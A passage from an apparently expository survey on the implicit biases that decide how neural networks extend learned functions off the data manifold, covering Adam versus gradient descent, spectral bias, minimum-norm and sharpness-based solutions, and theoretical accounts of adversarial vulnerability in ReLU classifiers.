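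*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) finds a similar sensitivity in linear classification. When the data were rotated by almost any angle, even a small one, adaptive methods reached a boundary further from the optimal one than gradient descent did. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect by fitting a matrix as a product of two factors from a fixed start and repeating the run in a rotated internal basis. The rotation changed Adam's fitted matrix by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's only by rounding error.

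Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, connect this mathematics to images. They describe an image by its frequencies, from slow changes in brightness to fine checkerboards. Each frequency mixes many pixels, so a frequency missing from the data is a normal direction tilted relative to the pixel axes. In a linear model, gradient descent never changes the weight on such a frequency. In a three-dimensional example, they show that sign gradient descent can increase this weight. Sign gradient descent is a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component.

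Ma and colleagues also trained networks on seven standard datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, a relative of Adam. The three methods reached similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but the SGD networks were considerably more robust to random noise and deliberate perturbations. Noise at the lowest frequencies harmed all the networks about equally, and the difference appeared at higher frequencies, where images have little energy. This fits the linear analysis but is not a clean test of it, because the high frequencies in real images are weak but not absent, and the networks trained with adaptive methods also tended to have larger Lipschitz constants overall.

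When the weights start at or near zero, almost nothing of the initialization can survive training, so the results show how much depends on the method. On the rotated STRIP, gradient descent from zero reaches the weights $(1.6,\,1.2)$, which have the smallest sum of squares of any perfect fit and a normal derivative of $0$. Adam reaches $(1.43,\,1.43)$, where the largest weight is as small as possible and the normal derivative is $0.29$. A third method trains a diagonal linear network, in which each weight is built from its own few trained factors. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that such a network, started close to zero, minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights. On the same two examples, that gives $(2.5,\,0)$ and a normal derivative of $-1.5$.

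## The view that networks choose smooth extensions

When training removes almost all of the starting function, something else must determine the extension. One candidate is the tendency toward slowly varying functions that Rahaman and colleagues call spectral bias. Experiments on the order in which networks learn support this idea, as do theorems showing that some forms of training end at the fit with the smallest norm.

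### Networks fit slow variation first

We can write almost any function as a sum of waves, and its Fourier spectrum lists the size of each wave. A wave's wavenumber $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by its wavelength. In several dimensions a wave also has a direction, so $k$ becomes a vector $\mathbf{k}$. The wave varies along $\mathbf{k}$ and is constant in directions perpendicular to it.

The spectrum of a ReLU network has to shrink at high wavenumbers. In one dimension, a tent-shaped function of height 1 and half-width $w$ has a spectrum of size

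$$\frac{2-2\cos(kw)}{w\,k^2},$$

which is never more than $4/(wk^2)$. The factor $k^2$ comes from the kinks, since each sudden change of slope contributes a term proportional to that change divided by $k^2$. Theorem 1 of Rahaman and colleagues gives the general rule for $d$ inputs. The spectrum falls as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost all directions, and as slowly as $k^{-2}$ in directions perpendicular to the borders between the network's linear pieces. The constant in front is at most proportional to the number of pieces times the steepest slope.

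This theorem covers every ReLU network, including one with a tall, narrow tent somewhere off $M$, so it does not rule out any degenerate solution that a ReLU network can represent. If the tent has a half-width of $0.001$, the decline begins only at wavenumbers in the thousands. A preference between these networks has to come from training.

In Experiment 1 of the same paper, Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 6 layers of 256 units to fit a sum of ten sine waves on the interval $[0,1]$, with $5, 10, \dots, 50$ cycles and random phases. They used 200 evenly spaced samples and 80,000 steps of Adam, with all the samples in each step. Every 100 steps, they measured how much of each wave the network had reproduced, and averaged the results over 10 runs. The network fitted the waves in order, from the lowest frequency to the highest.

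In a second version, the amplitudes rose from $0.1$ for the slowest wave to $1$ for the fastest. The slowest wave made up about 0.3% of the target's variance and the fastest about 26%, so fitting the fastest first would have reduced the error far more. The network still fitted the slow waves first. This is the most persuasive part of the experiment, because it separates the effect of frequency from that of amplitude.

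The same order appears in other settings. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, a 2025 review, reports it in high-dimensional problems and under quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of the loss's curvature as well as its gradient. Rahaman and colleagues also found it indirectly on MNIST. They trained a network to separate two classes of digits after adding noise to the labels, in the form of a wave that depends on the length of the image vector. Low-frequency noise harmed accuracy on clean validation labels, but high-frequency noise barely affected the best validation score, because the network fitted the true labels early and the noise only later.

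Their explanation is that a network's steepest slope is at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices, and that training increases these norms gradually, so the network can fit steep, rapid variation only later in training. In Experiment 1, the norms did rise as the network fitted higher frequencies.

A more exact account exists for models that are linear in their weights. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features of input $x$, and let the kernel $K(x,x')=\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$ measure how similar two inputs are. Write $r_i=f(x_i)-g_i$ for the error on example $i$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the list of errors to

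$$r \;\leftarrow\; \Bigl(I-\frac{2\eta}{N}\,\mathbf{K}\Bigr)\,r ,$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the $N\times N$ table of kernel values between training inputs. If we split $r$ into the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{K}$, the part with eigenvalue $\kappa$ shrinks by the factor $1-2\eta\kappa/N$ at every step. Error patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first, and for common kernels these are the slowly varying patterns.

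For CIRCLE with the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/(2\rho^2)}$ of width $\rho=0.5$, the eigenvalue for a wave with one cycle around the circle is about 24,000 times the eigenvalue for a wave with ten cycles. With small steps, the ten-cycle wave therefore takes about 24,000 times as long to learn.

For very wide networks, the same equation approximately describes training if the features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at their starting values. These features give the neural tangent kernel. *Spectral methods* (2026) notes that this explains the spectral bias in some architectures and situations. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the strength of the bias depends crucially on the activation function, and piecewise-linear units such as ReLU weaken the bias. Rahaman and colleagues found that extra depth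 considerably improves a network's ability to fit high frequencies, and that extra width helps less.

### Frequency on the manifold and in the ambient space

In Experiment 1 the data fill the whole input space, so no inputs lie off the manifold. When the data lie on a curve, a signal has one frequency measured in cycles along the curve and another that describes how fast the network has to vary in the ambient space. Spectral bias concerns the frequency in the ambient space.

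Rahaman and colleagues study the difference on the flower-shaped curves

$$\gamma_L(z)=\Bigl(1+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi Lz)\Bigr)\bigl(\cos 2\pi z,\ \sin 2\pi z\bigr),\qquad 0\le z\le 1,$$

which have $L$ petals and reduce to the unit circle at $L=0$. Consider an ambient wave with wave vector $\mathbf{k}$. At the point $\gamma(z)$ its phase is $\mathbf{k}\cdot\gamma(z)$, and as $z$ increases the phase changes at the rate

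$$l=\mathbf{k}\cdot\gamma'(z).$$

This is the local frequency of the wave along the curve. For a manifold of any dimension, the relation becomes $\mathbf{l}=J\mathbf{k}$, where row $i$ of the matrix $J$ is the derivative of $\gamma$ with respect to the latent coordinate $z_i$. Rahaman and colleagues derive this relation from an approximation that holds at high frequencies.

A signal with 200 cycles along the curve has $l=400\pi\approx1257$. Since $\mathbf{k}\cdot\gamma'$ is at most $\lVert\mathbf{k}\rVert\,\lVert\gamma'\rVert$, the ambient wavenumber has to be at least $l$ divided by the speed $\lVert\gamma'(z)\rVert$. On the unit circle the speed is $2\pi$, so the network needs a wavenumber of 200. On the 20-petal curve the speed depends on the place:

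| Place on the curve | Speed $\lVert\gamma'\rVert$ | Wavenumber needed for 200 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Unit circle, anywhere | 6.3 | 200 |
| 20 petals, side of a petal at radius 1 | 63.1 | 20 |
| 20 petals, tip of a petal | 9.4 | 133 |
| 20 petals, bottom of a gap | 3.1 | 400 |

The signal is easier to fit on the sides of the petals because the same number of cycles covers a much longer curve. The bottoms of the gaps are harder to fit than the circle, but few inputs fall there. For half of the inputs, the wavenumber needed is about 28 or less.

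Experiment 5 confirms that petals help the network learn high frequencies. The target is again a sum of ten sine waves of equal amplitude, now with $20, 40, \dots, 200$ cycles along the curve. The network from Experiment 1 receives the two coordinates of each of 1,000 points and trains for 50,000 steps. Rahaman and colleagues compared curves with 0, 4, 10 and 16 petals. At the fastest places on these curves, the 200-cycle wave needs wavenumbers of about 200, 89, 39 and 25, respectively. With more petals, the network learned the high frequencies sooner and reached a lower error, even though the curve looks more complicated.

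Experiment 6 repeats this for classification. The label is a thresholded sine wave with 50 to 400 cycles, and the curve has 0 to 20 petals. For a given signal, accuracy improved with the number of petals. Similarly, in an experiment on images, a network fitted random targets more quickly when the inputs were MNIST images that an autoencoder had rebuilt from 64 numbers than when they were random points in a flat 64-dimensional subspace. The two sets of inputs differ in more than curvature, so this is weaker evidence for the effect of curvature than the petal experiment.

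More petals do not remove the bias. *Addressing Spectral Bias of Deep Neural Networks by Multi-Grade Deep Learning* (2024) repeats the manifold experiment with frequencies twice as high and reports that ordinary training reduces the error slowly on high-frequency targets. To remedy this, it trains a sequence of shallow networks, each on the error remaining from the earlier ones.

The relation $l=\mathbf{k}\cdot\gamma'(z)$ also gives the best argument that spectral bias selects an extension. Because $\gamma'(z)$ is tangent to the curve, adding a normal component to $\mathbf{k}$ doesn't change $l$, the signal's local frequency on the curve. The shortest $\mathbf{k}$ for a given $l$ therefore has no normal component, and its wave is constant along the normal at that point. If networks tend to learn the lowest ambient frequencies, they should tend to learn functions that change little as the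 input leaves $M$.

### A preference in speed is not a choice of function

The experiments do not test this argument. In Experiment 5, Rahaman and colleagues measured the spectrum of $f\circ\gamma$, which depends only on the network's values on the curve. The network's spectrum in the ambient space depends on its values elsewhere. They show those values directly only in a picture of two networks that fit the same 20-petal data but differ markedly away from the curve.

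Spectral bias also does not by itself imply a smooth extension. It describes how quickly the error on the data falls at each frequency. Every degenerate solution has the same values on $M$, so the order in which training fits those values cannot alone determine which solution it reaches. If training runs long enough to fit the target, it also fits the high frequencies, as it did for the networks with noisy MNIST labels.

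The bias also does not remove high frequencies that are already present. Suppose a model on CIRCLE is linear in its weights and has $\sin(50(\lVert x\rVert^2-1))$ among its features. This feature is zero at every training input, so gradient descent never changes its weight. If the weight starts at $0.5$, the trained model contains a ripple whose normal derivative at $(1,0)$ is $50$, however smooth the rest of the function becomes.

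Learning speed still matters in practice because training stops after a finite time. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* notes that the high-frequency error often remains noticeable after the loss has levelled off. A network at that stage varies more slowly on $M$ than its target does. Whether it also varies slowly off $M$ depends on the features, since every training step also changes the function at points without data.

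Rahaman and colleagues also examined the solution that training reaches, rather than the path to it. They trained the network from Experiment 1 on a similar target, then moved its weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions. The high-frequency parts of the function changed much more than the low-frequency parts. They conclude that rapid variation requires finely tuned weights, and that such weights occupy a small volume of the weight space. If so, training might be less likely to end among them. But the experiment again uses one-dimensional data with no space off the manifold, and a starting function can contain variation that fitting the data does not require changing.

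### Smoothness as the smallest norm

A stronger version of the view singles out one function, the minimum-norm solution that gradient descent from zero reaches when a model is linear in its weights. If we define the norm of $f$ as the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it, then kernel regression without a penalty selects the function with the smallest norm among those that fit the data.

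For the Gaussian kernel of width $\rho$ the norm has an explicit form,

$$\lVert f\rVert_K^2 = C\int |\tilde f(\mathbf{k})|^2\,e^{\rho^2\lVert\mathbf{k}\rVert^2/2}\,d\mathbf{k},$$

where $\tilde f$ is the Fourier spectrum and $C$ a constant. With $\rho=1$, a wave with wavenumber 6 costs about 66 million times as much as a very slow wave of the same size. There is exactly one function of smallest norm, so every run from zero weights reaches the same extension.

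If the data lie on a flat $M$, with coordinates $x$ along it and $y$ perpendicular to it, this extension is

$$f(x,y)=e^{-\lVert y\rVert^2/(2\rho^2)}\,f(x,0).$$

Its normal derivative on $M$ is zero, as for the constant-normal extension, but the two differ further from $M$. On STRIP with $\rho=1$, the prediction at $(1,\,0.5)$ is $1.76$ instead of $2$, and far from the axis it returns to zero.

Wide ReLU networks come close to a similar rule. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, analyse networks with one hidden layer of $n$ units, trained by gradient descent with small steps. When $n$ is large, the hidden weights hardly move, so training approximately adjusts only the output weights and ends at the fit closest to the start. Jin and Montúfar work out what this means for the function. With one input, the trained network is within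 about $n^{-1/2}$ of the function $g$ that fits the data and minimizes

$$\int \frac{1}{\zeta(x)}\,\bigl(g''(x)-f_0''(x)\bigr)^2\,dx .$$

Here $f_0$ is the network's function before training, and $\zeta$ depends on the distribution of the starting weights and biases. The second derivative measures curvature, so the change that training makes to the function bends as little as possible.

If the starting weights and biases have suitable uniform distributions, $\zeta$ is constant over the range of the data and $g-f_0$ is a natural cubic spline, the curve statisticians have long used to draw a smooth line through points. With standard Gaussian starting values, the penalty $1/\zeta$ is proportional to $(1+x^2)^2$, so the penalty on bending the function is 25 times as large at $x=2$ as at $x=0$. What counts as smooth therefore depends on the initialization, even apart from the starting function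 $f_0$.

This theory also explains the order of learning. After $t$ steps, the network approximates a smoothing spline, which minimizes the squared error plus the same curvature penalty with a weight proportional to $1/t$. As this weight falls, the function goes from following only the broad trend to bending to meet each point. On this account, the same training process produces both spectral bias and the choice of a smallest-norm function.

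With several inputs, the second derivative gives way to a more complicated measure of curvature across the input space. For a suitable initialization the solution is again explicit:

$$g(x)-f_0(x)=\sum_{j=1}^N\lambda_j\lVert x-x_j\rVert^3+u\cdot x+v .$$

Fitting the data under the conditions $\sum_j\lambda_j=0$ and $\sum_j\lambda_jx_j=0$ determines $\lambda_j$, $u$ and $v$. The function therefore has about as many adjustable numbers as there are training examples, however many weights the network has.

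The penalty applies to the correction $g-f_0$, so the result gives only limited support for a preference for smooth functions. If $f_0$ is rough away from $M$, a smooth correction leaves most of that roughness in place. Two networks with different starting functions receive different corrections on the data and can still differ elsewhere. In this setting, the smoothness view therefore includes the initialization view. The penalty applies to the learned function itself only when $f_0$ is zero, which Jin and Montúfar point out can be achieved with a paired choice of starting weights.

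Their theorem has another gap on flat data, because the curvature penalty is zero for any linear function. In STRIP, $2x+by$ therefore has zero penalty for every $b$, and the spline problem does not determine the normal derivative. The theorem also applies to training on targets with a linear trend removed, and describes training on the original targets only approximately. The final value of $b$ depends on the weights, as it did in linear regression.

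### A smooth function can vary along the normals

On CIRCLE, the smoothest extension is not constant along the normals. The function $x_1$ fits the data and has no curvature anywhere in the plane, so it is also the spline solution when $f_0=0$. Yet its normal derivative at $(1,0)$ is 1. The extension that is constant along the normals, $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$, is curved, and near the centre it changes from $1$ to $-1$ over an arbitrarily short distance.

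This also shows that the earlier argument about the shortest $\mathbf{k}$ holds only at a single point. On a curved manifold the tangent direction changes from point to point, so a wave that is constant along the normal at one point varies along the normals at others. The smoothest function for the whole curve is therefore a compromise that depends on how smoothness is measured.

For the Gaussian kernel we can calculate this compromise. By symmetry the smallest-norm function has the form $R(\lVert x\rVert)\cos\theta$, and with $z=1/\rho^2$ its normal derivative at $(1,0)$ is

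$$R'(1)=\frac{z\,I_0(z)}{I_1(z)}-1-z,$$

where $I_0$ and $I_1$ are modified Bessel functions.

| Extension on CIRCLE | Normal derivative at $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|
| Spline with zero starting function | 1 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 2 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 1 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 0.5 | −0.37 |
| Constant-normal extension | 0 |

Each of the first four functions is the smoothest by its own measure, and all of them agree on the circle. The Gaussian kernel gives a zero normal derivative at a width of about $0.8$, but nothing in the training data favours that width. A preference for smoothness therefore excludes steep functions such as $x_1+10(\lVert x\rVert^2-1)$ but does not determine even the sign of the normal derivative.

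### Small weights do not mean few directions

Weight decay leads to another measure of smoothness. Jin and Montúfar cite work by Savarese and co-workers, who showed that very wide one-input ReLU networks with a penalty on the squared weights minimize the integral of $|g''|$ rather than its square. This integral is the total change of slope, so it is the same for one sharp kink as for a gradual bend with the same total change. The solutions therefore include functions made of a few straight pieces.

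The counterpart for several inputs is the $\mathcal{R}$-norm. We write a function as a linear function plus a weighted sum of ReLU units $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$, each with $\lVert w\rVert=1$, and add up the absolute values of the output weights. The linear part does not count toward the total. The $\mathcal{R}$-norm is the smallest total among all such ways of writing the function. A ridge function $\phi(w\cdot x)$ varies in only one direction, and its $\mathcal{R}$-norm is the total change of slope of $\phi$.

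On flat data, a small $\mathcal{R}$-norm partly favours functions that vary in few directions, because deleting the part of each unit's weights perpendicular to the data keeps the fit and never raises the norm. *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* (Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford, 2023) shows that this preference does not hold in general. Its main example is the parity function on the $2^d$ corners of a cube. Each corner is a list of $d$ coordinates equal to $1$ or $-1$, and its label is their product.

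A ridge function, which varies in only one direction, can fit these labels. The sum of the coordinates determines how many coordinates are $-1$, and the label changes sign whenever that number increases by one, so a zigzag function of the sum fits every corner. This function has about $d$ kinks, and its $\mathcal{R}$-norm is of order $d^{3/2}$. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that any ridge function that matches each label to within $1/2$ has an $\mathcal{R}$-norm of at least this order.

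Their lower-norm solution averages many simple functions. For each corner $w$, they take a narrow bump that equals the correct label at every corner $x$ with $w\cdot x=0$ and zero at all other corners. Each bump has a norm of order $\sqrt d$. For even $d$, every corner $x$ satisfies $w\cdot x=0$ for the same fraction $q$ of the corners $w$, where $q$ is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. The average of all the bumps at each corner is therefore $q$ times the correct label, and dividing by $q$ gives a perfect fit with a norm of order $d$.

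For $d=100$, the zigzag has an $\mathcal{R}$-norm of 1,980. The average of bumps has a norm of at most about 503, although it varies in all 100 directions. Ardeshir and colleagues also prove that every good fit to the full parity data has a norm of at least order $d$. They extend the averaging method to other rapidly oscillating ridge targets.

The corners of a cube do not lie on a low-dimensional flat manifold, so this result does not directly describe extensions off $M$. But it undermines the common inference that small weights produce functions that ignore unnecessary directions. It also weakens the case that minimizing the norm leads to correct predictions. With far fewer than about $d^2$ random corners as training data, the function of smallest $\mathcal{R}$-norm has a mean squared error close to 1, hardly better than always predicting zero, even though a number of examples proportional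 to $d$ is in principle enough to identify the parity function exactly.

### Norm against sharpness

All of these selections assume that training reaches the smallest norm. Lai and colleagues found that very small ReLU models end near the minimum-norm solution on high-dimensional random inputs, which gives this assumption only qualified support. In their two-unit model, one unit learns to fit the positive targets and the other the negative ones. The targets can be arbitrary numbers, so closeness to the smallest norm is no evidence that the function predicts well. The proof also assumes that every example starts on the active side of each unit. In their simulations of the one-unit model, an example with a positive target that started inactive stayed inactive, and training ended at a poor fit.

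The step size also affects which solution gradient descent reaches. The sharpness of a fit is the largest curvature of the training loss at its weights. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can generally settle only where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, because at sharper minima each step overshoots by more than the last. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) compared the solutions reached from the same start with different step sizes. Their basic setting was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 images from MNIST or from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They also varied the architecture, the loss and the amount of data.

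Below a critical step size, the norm and sharpness of the final weights hardly depended on the step size. The critical value was about 2 divided by the greatest sharpness encountered when training with infinitely small steps. Above it, larger steps led to lower sharpness and a larger norm. The solutions with the smallest norm never had the lowest test error. In some settings an intermediate step size gave the lowest error, and in others the error kept falling as the steps grew. These results show that common step sizes can lead away from the smallest norm. They do not show which solution behaves better off the manifold, because the errors were measured on ordinary test images.

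Low sharpness gives a weaker guarantee of generalization than a small norm does. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) studies inputs spread evenly through a ball. The generalization gap for solutions with small weights shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ with the number of samples $n$, whatever the dimension. If we know only that a solution is flat enough for gradient descent to settle there, the guarantee weakens rapidly as the dimension grows.

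A small model from Matveev and colleagues, $f(x)=w_1^2x_1+w_2^2x_2$, shows the effect on the normal derivative. Let it learn from a single example with input $(2,1)$ and target $2$, and write $a=w_1^2$ and $b=w_2^2$. Every perfect fit satisfies $2a+b=2$ and has sharpness $4(4a+b)=8a+8$. The smallest weights give $(a,b)=(1,0)$ with sharpness 16, while the lowest sharpness is 8, at $(0,2)$. If we regard the input as a point on the line through $(2,1)$ and the origin, these two fits have derivatives of $-0.45$ and $1.79$ in the normal direction $(-1,2)/\sqrt5$. With a step size of $0.2$, gradient descent can settle only on fits with sharpness at most 10, if it settles at all. These fits have $a\le0.25$ and normal derivatives of at least $1.23$.

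## The view that training favors fragile extensions

In the last example, a large step size pushed gradient descent towards fits with a large normal derivative. Several researchers argue that training tends to have a similar effect in general, selecting functions that change sharply close to the data even when other functions fit equally well and stay stable there. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples.

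An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network's output changes greatly although the right answer does not. Szegedy and co-workers reported in 2013 that trained deep networks are extremely vulnerable to such changes. Most later theory concerns two-class classification, where the sign of the output $f(x)$ gives the predicted class. The length of the shortest change that flips the sign measures how fragile $f$ is at $x$. If $f$ changes at rate $G$ in its steepest direction, a first estimate of this length is $|f(x)|/G$. Regression has no sign to flip, so one instead measures the largest error within a fixed distance of $x$.

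*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attack. An on-manifold attack moves the input along $M$ and tends to cross the true border between the classes as well as the network's, so a person would also change their answer. An off-manifold attack leaves $M$ and enters a region where the network's border is only an extrapolation, so its success depends on the choice of extension. In one of the paper's pictures, faint changes to the background of a handwritten 5 make a network classify it as a 3, though any person would still read a 5.

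### Tilted and dimpled boundaries

STRIP has the weakness in its simplest form. If we treat its targets $2$ and $-2$ as two classes and set $a=2$, the boundary between them is the line $2x+by=0$. The distance from $(1,0)$ to this line is $2/\sqrt{4+b^2}$, which is $1$ for $b=0$, about $0.20$ for $b=10$ and about $0.05$ for $b=40$. All these models classify both training inputs correctly. As $b$ grows, the boundary tilts until it nearly lies along the data, so a short step in the $y$ direction crosses it.

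Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed this picture in 2016, calling it boundary tilting, and analysed it for linear networks. It shows that a model can be fragile without curvature or complexity, but it does not explain why training would produce a tilt. On exactly flat data, gradient descent from zero weights gives $b=0$ and no tilt.

A straight boundary cannot separate classes that alternate along $M$. The dimpled manifold model, which Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed in 2021, covers this case. They argue that during training the boundary first aligns with the data manifold and then develops small dimples, so that it passes just to one side of the examples of one class and just to the other side of the rest. The function $f(x,y)=h(x)+sy$ has this shape if $h$ alternates between $1$ and $-1$ along the $x$-axis. Its boundary is the curve $y=-h(x)/s$, which stays within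 $0.1$ of the data when $s=10$. A perpendicular step of just over $0.1$ is therefore enough to change the predicted class of any example.

In experiments on synthetic and realistic datasets, Shamir and co-workers found that trained boundaries do lie close to the data, so that very small perpendicular moves change the prediction. One objection is that the model describes the boundary's shape without explaining its cause. In the example, the labels determine $h$ but not $s$, and with $s=0.1$ the same labels would give a boundary 10 units away from most examples. The model is also incomplete, because later theorems proved that small attacks exist within the span of the training data too. Experiments also suggest that some adversarial examples carry real information about the class, which an accident of geometry would not explain.

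### Weaknesses that training leaves in place

For flat data, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi supply the missing cause in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. The inputs lie in a subspace $P$ of $\mathbb{R}^d$ that has $\ell$ perpendicular directions. Their number and arrangement within $P$ are arbitrary. The network has $m$ hidden units and no biases:

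$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each entry of $w_i$ starts as a Gaussian random number with variance $1/d$. Each $u_i$ is chosen at random from $1/\sqrt m$ and $-1/\sqrt m$ and stays fixed, so gradient descent or SGD trains only the first layer. The loss is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yN(x)})$, where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$.

Training on flat data freezes $\hat w_i$, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to $P$. At a point $x_0$ of $P$, the perpendicular part of the gradient is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over the active units. The frozen parts have no influence on which units are active, because $x_0$ has no perpendicular component. With $k$ active units, we are therefore adding $k$ independent random vectors, each with a squared length of about $\ell/(md)$. The sum has a squared length of about $k\ell/(md)$, and Theorem 4.1 guarantees at least half of this:

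$$\lVert\Pi_{P^\perp}\nabla N(x_0)\rVert\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-e^{-\ell/16}.$$

If 784 pixels vary in only 50 directions and half the units are active, the typical length is $0.68$ and the guaranteed length is $0.48$. When the data have fewer dimensions, $\ell$ and the gradient are larger.

A large gradient at one point does not prove that a short flip exists, because ReLU units switch on and off as the input moves. Theorem 5.1 therefore constructs the perturbation. For an input that the network assigns to the positive class, it is a multiple of

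$$\sum_{u_i<0}\hat w_i-\sum_{u_i>0}\hat w_i .$$

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. A step in this direction therefore increases the argument of each unit with a negative output weight and decreases the argument of the others, so the output falls until its sign changes. For the negative class, the step goes the opposite way. If $k'$ is the number of active units that pull the output towards the other class, the length of the step is at most

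$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac d\ell}.$$

A single direction flips every input in $P$, and only the length of the step varies. Melamed and colleagues also estimate $N(x_0)$. The logistic loss has a tiny gradient once an example is well on the correct side, so training effectively stops when the smallest outputs reach the order of $\log^2 d$. An input with entries of about 1 has length $\sqrt d$, which is much larger than $\log^2 d$ when $d$ is large.

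"Large" is necessary here because the theorem assumes $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which Melamed and colleagues describe as a technical limitation of their proof. With $d=784$ and $\ell=734$, this allows at most three hidden units. If one of the three counts towards $k'$, the bound is about 35 times the output. Even for an output of 1, this exceeds 28, the length of a typical input. The bound on the gradient does not restrict the width in this way, so it is more informative about networks of ordinary size.

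They analyse two remedies, smaller starting weights and weight decay. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, the perpendicular gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. With $\beta=1/(d\sqrt2)$ it is at most $1/\sqrt d$, and on the first estimate a flip then requires a step about as long as the input. Weight decay shrinks the frozen parts at every step, so it has the same effect as starting with smaller weights.

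Melamed and colleagues trained networks on 7 points along a line in the plane and on 25 points in a flat surface in three dimensions. With default settings, the decision boundary passed close to the data. With smaller initial weights or weight decay, it was much further from the data in the perpendicular direction, and in some runs it was almost perpendicular to the data. They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, and on points from a sphere of 28 dimensions inside a space of 784. When they shrank the first layer's initial weights, attacks off the subspace had to be longer to succeed, but attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. This suggests that the two kinds of weakness have different causes.

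Melamed and colleagues state their theorems for classification, but the argument also applies to squared loss, which likewise leaves $\hat w_i$ unchanged. In regression, the output at a training input is close to its target, and the theorem on the gradient directly bounds the normal derivative.

The theorems, however, only sharpen the view that initialization determines the function off $P$. They do not show that training favors fragile functions. Setting every $\hat w_i$ to zero would give a network with the same outputs on $P$ and a normal derivative of zero, and training moves neither towards this network nor away from it. The stronger claim is that training itself makes the function fragile.

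### When a larger margin makes a network less robust

The stronger claim rests on a property of the logistic loss. This loss is never exactly zero, so once a network classifies every example correctly, larger weights reduce the loss further and the weights grow without limit. Only their direction can settle. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky in later work, identified where it settles. Their theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights $\theta$ by a factor $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. If the loss becomes small enough, the direction of $\theta$ approaches that of a stationary point of the problem

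$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every example } i .$$

Researchers call this margin maximization because the smallest weights that reach an output of 1, when rescaled to a given size, produce the largest output of any weights of that size. A stationary point, or KKT point, satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum.

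For a linear classifier, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, so the classifier with the largest margin is also the most robust. Lyu and Li expected margin and robustness to be closely related in ReLU networks too. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) show in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that maximizing the margin can conflict with robustness.

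A network can fit 100 mutually perpendicular inputs of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, half of them in each class, by using a separate hidden unit for each input $x_j$, with weights $2x_j/10{,}000$ and a bias of $-1$. The unit outputs 1 at $x_j$ and is well below its activation threshold at the other inputs. To change an input's class, an attacker has to move it a distance of about 71, which is half the distance between two inputs and the best that any classifier can achieve.

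Another network has only two units and no biases. The first unit's weights are the sum of the 50 positive inputs divided by 10,000, and the second's are computed the same way from the negative inputs. The output is the first unit minus the second. This network also returns the required $1$ or $-1$ at every input. But moving against all the positive inputs and towards all the negative ones changes 100 small contributions at once, so a step of length 10 reaches the boundary.

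The margin problem strongly favours the second network. We can scale a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weight down without changing the function. At the best scaling, a unit's contribution to the quantity being minimized is its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weights and bias. The robust network's contributions are about 1 per unit, or 100 in total, mostly because of the biases. The total for the two-unit network is $0.14$.

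The theorem of Vardi and colleagues does not depend on comparing two particular networks. It considers $m$ inputs of length $\sqrt d$, at least a fraction $c$ of them in each class, with

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3\,(\max_{i\ne j}|x_i\cdot x_j|+1)} .$$

At every stationary point of the margin problem, subtracting a suitable multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$ from the positive training inputs and adding it to the negative ones changes the network's classification of every training example. This perturbation has length of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, although there is always a robust network whose classifications change only under perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The result holds for two-layer ReLU networks of any width and any starting weights from which training reaches a small loss. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it also transfers from one trained network to another.

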